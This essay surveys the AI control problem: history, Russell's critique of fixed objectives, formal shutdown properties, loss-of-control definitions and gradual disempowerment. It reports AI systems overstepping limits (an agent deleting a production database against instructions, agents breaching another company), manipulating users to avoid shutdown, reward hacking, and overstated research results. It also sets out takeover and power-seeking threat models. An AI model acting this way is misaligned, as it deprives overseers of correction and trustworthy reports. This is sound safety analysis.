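# The Control Problem: How Humans Could Keep Lasting Power over Machines More Capable than Themselves

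## Where the question comes from, and the ideas needed to follow it

The control problem is the question of how people could permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves. It belongs to research on artificial intelligence (AI), though philosophers and economists supplied many of the ideas needed to state it. The name covers two questions that writers do not always distinguish. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the narrow one as how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human in nearly all areas that matter. The wide one is how to make sure that an AI system turns out well by human standards, which many researchers call value alignment. The survey links the narrow sense to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the wide sense to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though Russell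 himself defines the problem narrowly in *Human Compatible*, as retaining "absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us".

Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's most widely used textbook with Peter Norvig. His version of the question is the one most often repeated. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they therefore face the problem of retaining power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) said he had researched this problem for a decade.

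The question is about keeping power forever, so a safeguard that works for only ten years, or against only one generation of machines, is not enough.

### From Turing to Russell

The worry is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) as a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In it he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that the species would still feel "greatly humbled". Turing said little about how machines would take control,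 beyond observing that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He left open why they would want control and whether people would still be able to switch them off.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), supplied much of what was missing. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction, could beat the people who had written them. Wiener thought this refuted the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone has put in. His main concern was speed, because people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, just as a driver may not react until the car has hit the wall. In his plainest example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum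 productivity makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener drew from this the warning that later writers remember him for. If people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want, and not a mere "colorful imitation" of it. The harm is limited if the purpose is right or if someone can still step in. Wiener also thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and compared such machines to the clever Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman master.

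I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added an account of how fast the change might come. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he thought, would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was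 "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, and an article on the technology site Gizmodo complains, with reason, that later writers often drop it. But a machine docile enough to explain honestly how to control it would already be largely under control, so Good had named the requirement without saying how to meet it.

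Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. On this view, which he called the orthogonality thesis, intelligence alone would not make a machine docile or decent. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, then turned a scattered set of warnings into a research problem and sorted the possible answers into two kinds. People can limit what an AI is able to do (capability control) or shape what it is motivated to do (motivation selection). A commentary published by the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, notes that much of the book's argument depends on timing. Either kind of method has to be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage over the people trying to apply it.

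Russell already worked in the field these warnings were about. The 1995 first edition of his textbook with Norvig closed with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", but it reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he had decided that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and that November he tried the idea out on a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery. He asked them to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. In a later version of the talk, humanity answers with an out-of-office reply. *Human Compatible* added a diagnosis in 2019. Russell argues there that the danger comes from how AI researchers have defined success, so the remedy has to begin with a different definition.

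### Agents, objectives and evidence

The diagnosis uses a few terms from decision theory. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, including people, robots, corporations and even thermostats. It need not be conscious or act on someone else's behalf. An objective, or utility function, is a rule that scores outcomes. An agent is rational to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell traces this idea to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end as given.

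Suppose that a navigation app has to get a traveller to a railway station. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 70 when there is a jam. The back roads always take 45. From past weekdays the app has a probability of 30 percent for a jam, and this starting probability, which it holds before seeing any evidence about today, is its prior. If its objective is to keep the journey short, it weights each possible time by its probability and adds up the results:

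Motorway: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 minutes
Back roads: 45 minutes

The app picks the motorway. Then a roadside sensor reports slow traffic, which it does on 80 percent of jammed days and, wrongly, on 20 percent of clear ones. Out of 100 weekdays, the sensor reports slow traffic on 24 of the 30 jammed days and 14 of the 70 clear ones. The motorway is jammed on 24 of those 38 days, so the report raises the probability of a jam from 30 percent to about 63 percent. Revising a prior like this is called updating, and it follows Bayes' rule. The expected time on the motorway is now about 55 minutes, so the app switches to the back roads.

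Minutes may be the wrong thing to count, however. The French theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome, which the app has just done by minimising expected minutes. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced external quantities such as money with an internal one, which he called utility. Suppose a traveller's train leaves in 50 minutes, and arriving before then has a utility of 1 and arriving later has a utility of 0. Before the sensor reports anything, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.7 and the back roads have an expected utility of 1. The back roads are therefore better by the traveller's objective, even though the motorway is better by the app's.

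John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern completed this line of thought in 1944. They showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem doesn't specify which utility function the agent maximises. An app that minimises expected minutes satisfies the conditions, yet without the sensor it makes this traveller miss the train on three weekdays in ten. Its arithmetic is correct and its traffic estimates are reasonable, but its objective is misspecified, meaning it differs from what the person meant.

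Better information would hide the fault. If the app always had accurate traffic data, it would choose the motorway on clear days and avoid it on jammed ones, and the traveller would catch every train. Many misspecified objectives do no damage for similar reasons. Russell's argument concerns the ones that do more damage as the machine becomes more capable.

### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, a phrase he borrows from physics. People give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and a cost for each road, and finds the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system receives numerical rewards, and learns the behaviour that earns the most of them over time. Control theory, statistics, operations research and economics use the same approach, minimising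 costs or maximising welfare. Russell does not dispute the model's achievements, which include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess suits it especially well, because the rules say exactly what counts as winning and nothing outside the board is at stake.

Russell nevertheless calls the standard model a mistake, for two reasons. First, outside games and laboratories, there is very little chance that anyone can write down what people want completely and correctly. Second, he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that AI researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits humans and applied it to machines. It makes sense to judge humans by how well they achieve their own objectives, because humans are entitled to have them, but machines have no such entitlement. It is irrational for people to deploy a capable machine whose objective may well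 differ from what they want.

Russell usually illustrates the danger of a wrong objective with King Midas. As AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates on AI, retells the story, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. His food, drink and family turned to gold, and he died in misery and starvation. The magic worked flawlessly, but the objective gave a high score to gold and none to anything else. If the magic had been weaker and could change only one object a day, Midas would have ended up richer and alive. Russell worries that the same wrong objective becomes more dangerous as the machine pursuing it becomes more competent, even if the machine is not conscious or hostile. Asked in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization* about machines that might see humans as rivals, Russell replied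 that the issue is less "power" and "winning" than objectives that people have specified incorrectly or incompletely.

In *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell presents social media as a Midas story that has already happened. A platform sets its recommendation algorithm to maximise clicks. The algorithm can do this by learning what people want to see, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. The example is a good illustration but rather weak evidence. In his Senate testimony, Russell bases the claim about manipulation on theoretical analysis and simulations, and adds that outside researchers cannot run the large experiments that would test it because the companies do not give them the necessary access.

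The legend also assumes that Midas cannot take the wish back in time. People give bad instructions every day and withdraw them when they see the results, and a machine that accepted the withdrawal would be a nuisance at worst. So the story is a guide to the control problem only if Wiener's other condition also holds, which is that people can no longer interrupt what they have started. Russell thinks it will hold, because a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would have reason to guard against interference, but that is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

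Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the standard model less well. In their first stage of training they learn to imitate human writing, without being given a goal such as checkmate. Russell (2024), in *AI*, considers this worse, because human writers have goals and a system trained to imitate them is likely to acquire similar goals and pursue them on its own account. His example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages urging a married journalist to leave his wife. Russell remarks that wanting to marry someone is a normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine. His inference is plausible, but one conversation is weak evidence for it. Imitation is also only part of the training. Russell explains in his testimony that, in a later stage, people rank the model's answers, the system learns a measure of quality from the rankings,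 and developers use that measure to improve the model's behaviour. This stage does give the machine an objective to maximise, but the objective is only an estimate of what people approve of, and it can be wrong in the way Midas's wish was.

### A different question

The standard definition calls a machine intelligent if what it does is likely to achieve its own objectives. Russell proposes aiming instead for beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. This definition is harder to build on because those objectives are in us, so a machine that has to serve them must start with incomplete information about them. Its prior can cover what a traveller wants as well as the traffic, and the traveller's behaviour can count as evidence. Russell and his colleagues have developed this idea in a family of models called assistance games.

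The question changed along with the definition. In his 2024 talk, Russell repeated the old question of how people can retain power forever over machines more powerful than themselves, and answered, "Obviously, we can't." He then asked for a mathematically defined problem such that, if a machine solves it, people are guaranteed to be happy with the result, no matter how well the machine solves it. "Maximise gold" fails this test because a better solution is a worse outcome. If an objective passed, greater competence would reduce danger, and people would have no reason to fear a more capable machine as long as it was working on that problem. The new question also moves the difficulty to the time before the machine exists, when people still have the advantage and are choosing what it will do.

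Russell has since made the same demand of the companies building such systems. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt, he said that the companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but conceded that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI.

An answer to the second question, which is about contentment, may not answer the first, which is about power, because people can have either without the other. Russell himself describes a future of "lotus eaters", taken from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity grows steadily feebler as machines take over running civilisation. He replies that people do not, in the long run, want to become feeble or dependent, so a machine that truly served their preferences would leave them in charge and let them switch it off. Whether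 that works depends on what people's preferences turn out to be, and on whether those preferences stay the same when very capable machines are satisfying them.

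## Control and the loss of control

Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, so being content is not enough. Suppose a landlord controls the boiler in a tenant's flat, and both like the flat warm. The tenant is comfortable all winter but has no power over the heating, because the flat would go cold if the landlord changed his mind. Who has power depends on what would happen if the two disagreed, so if they never do, people may not find out who has it.

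### Setting goals and reaching them

Control is harder to define. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely establish what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are plausibly attainable and not certain to be met anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner does not control the draw.

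They separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal, and they list four things that control requires. Suppose an office manager uses a thermostat and a boiler to keep the building between 18 and 22°C. First, the manager must be able to set the target and change it later. Second, the equipment must form a working loop that measures the temperature, decides whether to heat, acts, and measures again. Third, it needs enough capacity to cope with the weather, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. A boiler too small for a cold January lacks it. Fourth, the parts must not work against each other, as they would if a ventilation system with its own target kept blowing the warm air out.

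This view of control raises the question of who has it, and at what level. A delivery company decides which parcels go where and sets the route, while its driver decides how to drive the truck. If the company changes the route, the driver still controls the truck. It also follows that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Such courts can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system runs them. Conversely, humanity might keep control of things it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

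This definition, however, is too wide for the control problem. It counts a farmer who loses a harvest to drought as having lost control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have existed for a long time. More seriously, it may count the tenant with the agreeable landlord as having control, since the tenant sets a goal and reaches it every winter. Whether it does depends on what "reliably" means, which Chin and colleagues leave to the context. A machine more capable than people may not keep going along with their wishes as the landlord does. Control over a machine therefore has to mean, more narrowly, that people can set what the system pursues and can correct or stop it when they choose.

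### Being able to stop a machine

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalises the ability to stop a machine. Its example is a future, highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users value the conversation, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot can undermine a user's control by steering the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or by carrying on after the user has asked, for instance by opening a new chat window.

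Let H = 0 mean that the person asks for shutdown, S = 0 that the system shuts down, and U the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt then define three properties:

Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
Vigilance: if E[U | what the person knows] < E[U if S = 0 | what the person knows], then H = 0
Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0

A system is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the person asks. This must hold even for requests the person would never in fact have made, so a chatbot that talks every user out of complaining, but would ignore a complaint, is not obedient. Any agents the system has set to work must stop as well.

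A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever stopping would be better in expectation, given what they know. Caution prevents a system from making itself indispensable. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its payroll, and the agent reorganises the records so that nobody else can use them. The agent would stop if the manager asked, but the manager would be foolish to ask, because the staff would go unpaid. With a cautious system, people can always switch it off without ending up below the neutral level.

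A system is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a system never leaves the person with an expected outcome below the neutral level. But they point out that the property depends on both the machine and the person. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an alert adult but not with a child.

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative, shutdown alignment, in which the system shuts down whenever the person would be better off if it did, whether or not anyone has asked. A third property, non-obstruction, concerns people who change their minds. Suppose a user once enjoyed the chatbot but comes to dislike it and asks it to stop. The chatbot is non-obstructive if the user is at least as well off as they would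 be with it switched off, both after this change of mind and after every other change under consideration.

### Control, alignment and safety

Alignment means that a machine's goals match people's, and one of the chatbots in this model shows why control is different. This chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what would be good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so the chatbot stops exactly when it should and counts as shutdown aligned. But if a user simply wants the chatbot to obey, the user's expected utility falls to −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot were switched off. The chatbot was serving users well without being under their control, and they would have discovered this only when they wanted something else.

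Control can also exist without alignment. Wiener's bottle factory had the wrong objective, but an owner who checked it every evening and could stop the line would have lost only a day's bottles. This is why people value control over machines they do not fully trust, and value it less as they come to trust them.

Neither property is the same as safety, which means that no harm results. A machine that perfectly obeys a poisoner is under control, and may even share the poisoner's aims, but it is dangerous to everyone else. Carey and Everitt note that users may make harmful requests, and that designers must then limit what users can control. A chatbot that refuses to help the poisoner gives the user less control, though its developer may still have full control. A system can also be safe without being under control. Nobody can command a weather satellite whose radio receiver has failed, but the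 failure does no harm if the transmitter keeps sending good data.

Even a system that satisfies shutdown instructability can do things most people would object to. Carey and Everitt describe a system that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. As long as the good outweighs the bad, a vigilant person has no reason to switch it off, so the system still meets their definition. The definition protects people from being worse off with the machine than without it, but it doesn't protect them from manipulation.

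### How much has to go wrong

Governments and researchers define loss of control in very different ways. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so losing any one of these abilities is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much narrower definition, which requires that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

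The 2025 edition of the same report had required "no clear path to regaining control". That wording left out cases where people might know how to regain control but could do so only by causing ruinous harm, for example by shutting down the computers that hospitals run on. The new wording counts these cases as a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its approach on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive indefinitely in a marginal position.

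Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to settle the matter by looking at what researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

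- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which Stix and colleagues adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow because the system resists removal.
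- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

None of the 12 scenarios fell below the threshold, so Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviation should not count as loss of control. This inference is rather weak, because they had selected works about the implications of future AI, and people who write such scenarios tend to write about disasters. The cheapest scenario they plotted would cost about $30 billion, so these works give little guidance on where a lower limit should be.

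The definitions lead to different conclusions about an event that Stix and colleagues discuss. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database, although its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. On a literal reading of the EU Code, this was a loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. On the International AI Safety Report's definition it was not, because people regained control easily, and the report treats such events as reliability problems. Stix and colleagues call it a Deviation. They also doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include it, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. This is a fair reading of the Code, but it makes the definition depend on a condition in a different part of the appendix.

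| Event | European Commission, read literally | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database against instructions, and its user easily regains control | Loss | No loss | Deviation |
| An AI system locks people out of critical infrastructure, and they get it back slowly and at great cost | Loss | Loss | Bounded loss |
| People can never again overrule machines that treat them well | Loss | Loss | Unclear |
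| People can still switch the machines off, but can no longer manage without them | No loss while shutdown works | Set aside as "passive" loss | Outside their scope |

The third row matters most to the question of keeping power forever. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they used the same economic estimate for both. A permanent loss of control that leaves people comfortable therefore has no clear place on their graph. One could argue that permanent subordination counts as Strict loss, which they tie to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but it might cause no economic damage.

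Other definitions are wider still. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Requiring prediction seems too strict, because nobody can predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human, yet its owner can close it at any time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, defines loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel was examining an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident seems to fit the panel's definition for as long as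 it lasted, but it would fit the International AI Safety Report's only if stopping the agents had been extremely costly.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. It contrasts this with an older view, which it attributes to Russell, that a capable system either remains under human control or does not. Both views can be right, because control can weaken gradually, as a manager's does when an agent follows nine instructions in ten, until people can no longer recover it. That point matters most for the control problem, so it makes sense to keep "loss of control" for situations in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or could do so only by making extreme sacrifices. Smaller failures are still worth recording, because some may be early signs of larger ones.

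### Losing control gradually

Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when it happened. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on active loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the machines' judgement. Either kind can be sudden or gradual. An AI agent that spent five years collecting permissions it did not need would cause an active loss slowly. A government that handed its air defences to AI in the first week of a war might suffer a passive loss very fast.

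*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control slowly and passively. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, the economy, culture and states could each stop serving human preferences as AI spreads through them, because their incentives would change. Eventually people would be unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

Citizens could lose control of their state without any machine disobeying anyone. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content, whether or not its leaders care about them. If AI systems came to do most of this work, the government could tax the companies that own the systems and run its offices and army with machines. Elections might continue, but citizens who objected to a policy would have much less tax and labour to withhold.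 Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another, since companies that no longer need workers have less reason to lobby for the schools and hospitals that workers use.

One objection is that people delegate all the time without losing control. A city that leaves its water supply to engineers can dismiss them and hire others. Delegation becomes a loss of control only if people cannot reverse it without intolerable hardship, so anyone who argues that people will lose control to AI has to show that they could not. The best reason to think so is competition. Any company could give up AI, but none could afford to lose the customers who would go to rivals that kept it. Companies would have to stop together, and a government would have to make them, but governments compete with each other too, which could discourage any one of them from acting alone.

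People might also keep power because they would still own the machines and have the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many countries they keep their incomes and considerable political influence, so usefulness is not the only source of power. But pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to retire one day. A population that nobody needed would have to rely on its legal rights alone, and it is hard to say how long those would last, because there is no close precedent. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody knows how strong it would be.

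Russell worries that machines could enfeeble people. His reply is that machines which truly served people's preferences would stand back and make them do things for themselves. But effort is tiring, he writes, and people may shortsightedly design machines that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". The next generation of machines could be a little more helpful again. Each step would leave people less able to reverse the next, though no single step would look like giving up control.

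In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the story behind this worry, people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. Over the generations they come to revere it and forget how it works as a whole. When the repair apparatus breaks down, nobody can mend it, and they die. The Machine has no plan to take over, and until it fails it does almost everything they ask. By the narrowest definitions of control, they had it until near the end, because nothing was resisting them, but they had lost the ability to do anything with it.

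Kulveit and Russell describe different losses of control, although the two could occur together. In Kulveit's account, institutions stop responding to people, who may still be competent. Russell describes people becoming incompetent, even though the machines may still respond to them. A law that guaranteed people a share of the machines' income would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

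### An autopilot, a minister and an adviser nobody can check

An airline crew flying on autopilot has control by almost any definition, even though it doesn't touch the controls for most of the journey. The crew sets the altitude and heading, watches the instruments, and can disconnect the autopilot at any time. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation, "loss of control" can mean either that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command an unmanned aircraft. If a remotely piloted aircraft stops responding to commands but still lands safely at the right airport, its pilot has lost control only in the second sense.

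Now suppose the airline crew has relied on the autopilot for so long that nobody on board can fly by hand. The autopilot still disconnects when asked, so it is obedient, but it fails the test of caution, because disconnecting in the air would probably kill everyone. Carey and Everitt suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that a system stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. For an autopilot, this requires a pilot who can take over, so even a perfectly working off switch is of little use once people have lost the skill that the machine replaced.

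A minister who depends on expert advisers chooses the aims of an economic policy but can't check the calculations behind it, and may not even understand them. She can still dismiss her advisers, and if they were machines, her situation would not count as a loss of control under the definitions in the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she keeps control at the higher level, where she sets the aims, and gives up some control at the lower level, where others work out the means.

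This is tolerable because she has other ways to find out whether the advice is bad. She can ask a rival economist, listen to the opposition, and see whether unemployment goes up. The advisers also have careers to lose, and they are not much cleverer than the people who check them. If all her advisers, her critics' advisers and the statistical office came to rely on the same AI system, she would have the same formal authority but hardly any of these checks.

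The hardest case is a benevolent machine that always obeys, including when told to stop, but whose advice nobody can check. People come to no harm, and the machine passes the EU Code's tests of whether people can direct, modify and shut down a system. It is also aligned and safe by assumption.

The trouble with vigilance is that people who never ask a benevolent machine to stop count as vigilant, since they never have a good reason to ask. If that machine were replaced by one that obeyed just as promptly but gave subtly harmful advice, people would have the same information as before, so they would behave the same way and fail to stop a machine they ought to stop. They counted as vigilant in the first case only because the machine was benevolent.

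Russell's definition of power gives the same result. These people achieve their objectives because the machine has the same objectives, much as the tenant stays warm because the landlord does. Unlike the tenant, they have a switch that works, but to get any power from it they would need evidence about the machine's advice from a source other than the machine.

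## The argument that control is at risk, premise by premise

Turing expected machines to take control, and Wiener explained how a machine with the wrong purpose could do harm. The argument that people are likely to lose control of AI joins these two ideas and adds some others. It has five premises:

1. Greater capability gives greater power.
2. Machines will surpass people in the capabilities that bring power.
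3. The machines' objectives will differ from people's.
4. Most objectives give a capable machine reason to resist being switched off and to gain resources.
5. People who lost control could not get it back.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known versions of this argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out to attack in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith adds that there will be strong incentives to build such machines, and that machines with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than machines with the right ones, yet still attractive enough to deploy.

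Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, the chance is 77 percent, and at 50 percent each, it is 3 percent. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different estimates for all five. The total risk also includes the chance that people lose control by gradually delegating everything, without any machine resisting them.

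### Does capability give power?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls this the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet whether they survive now depends on what people decide about logging, mining and hunting. Few people wish gorillas harm, and gorillas are in danger mostly because people want the forest for something else.

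The comparison with gorillas has some weak points, because power comes from more than individual intelligence. An unarmed person who meets an angry gorilla will probably lose, and for most of the history of our species people were no threat to gorillas in general. People became dangerous because they accumulated knowledge, lived in larger groups and made better tools, while their brains changed little. Even among people, the cleverest don't rule the others. But this is not very reassuring about AI, because a language model starts out with much of the knowledge that people have written down, and its owner can run thousands of copies that work together.

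A more serious difference is that gorillas didn't design people. They couldn't test early humans, change their motives or decide not to create them. Humans also inherited drives for food, status and territory from evolution, and machines may have nothing similar. The comparison shows how badly the less capable side can fare when the more capable side has different goals, but it can't show that machines will have different goals from ours.

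Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, raised another objection in a 2019 public exchange with Russell and others, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that physics limits even a superintelligent machine and that people could attack it physically, just as a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. LeCun is right that the weaker side can do a lot of damage, but viruses have killed millions of people without gaining control over anyone. The threat of damage might still give people strong bargaining power if they could wreck every data centre and live without them.

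### Will machines surpass people where it matters?

Russell warns against imagining intelligence as a single scale on which machines will overtake people. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. The argument therefore depends on machines being better than people at the particular things that bring power, such as planning over long periods, persuading people, making money, breaking into computers and inventing weapons.

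The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. In *The Problem* (2024), it argues that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can often give an AI system ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of our ancestors' brains. Russell makes the same point by asking what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

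These are good reasons to think that machines could surpass people, but they don't show that anyone will build such machines soon. The best evidence that someone will is recent. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analyst who writes as djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

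A computer can check whether an answer is right in mathematics, as it can in Go, but nobody can check a plan for winning an election or running a company that way. AI research lies somewhere in between. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and both overstated their results.

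Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI being able to improve AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gained access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the strongest sign so far that the feedback Good described has begun. But an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, repeatedly, and a single doubling doesn't show that. Outsiders also can't judge the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

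Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do the work of human professionals. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predictions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

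These forecasts are about different milestones, and the panel answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results. Its dates also don't account for doubts about whether the milestone will come this century. Even so, the disagreement is mostly about timing. Twenty extra years would help people greatly in preparing, but would not make the premise false. People want to keep control permanently, so a machine that arrives in 2050 is as much of a problem as one that arrives in 2030.

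### Will their objectives differ from ours?

Russell's best-known argument for this premise assumes the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. He imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

Researchers have seen harmless versions of this many times. Thorstad mentions an agent that had to minimise the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it turned the red brick on its end instead. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek the keys themselves, and when there were plenty of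 keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

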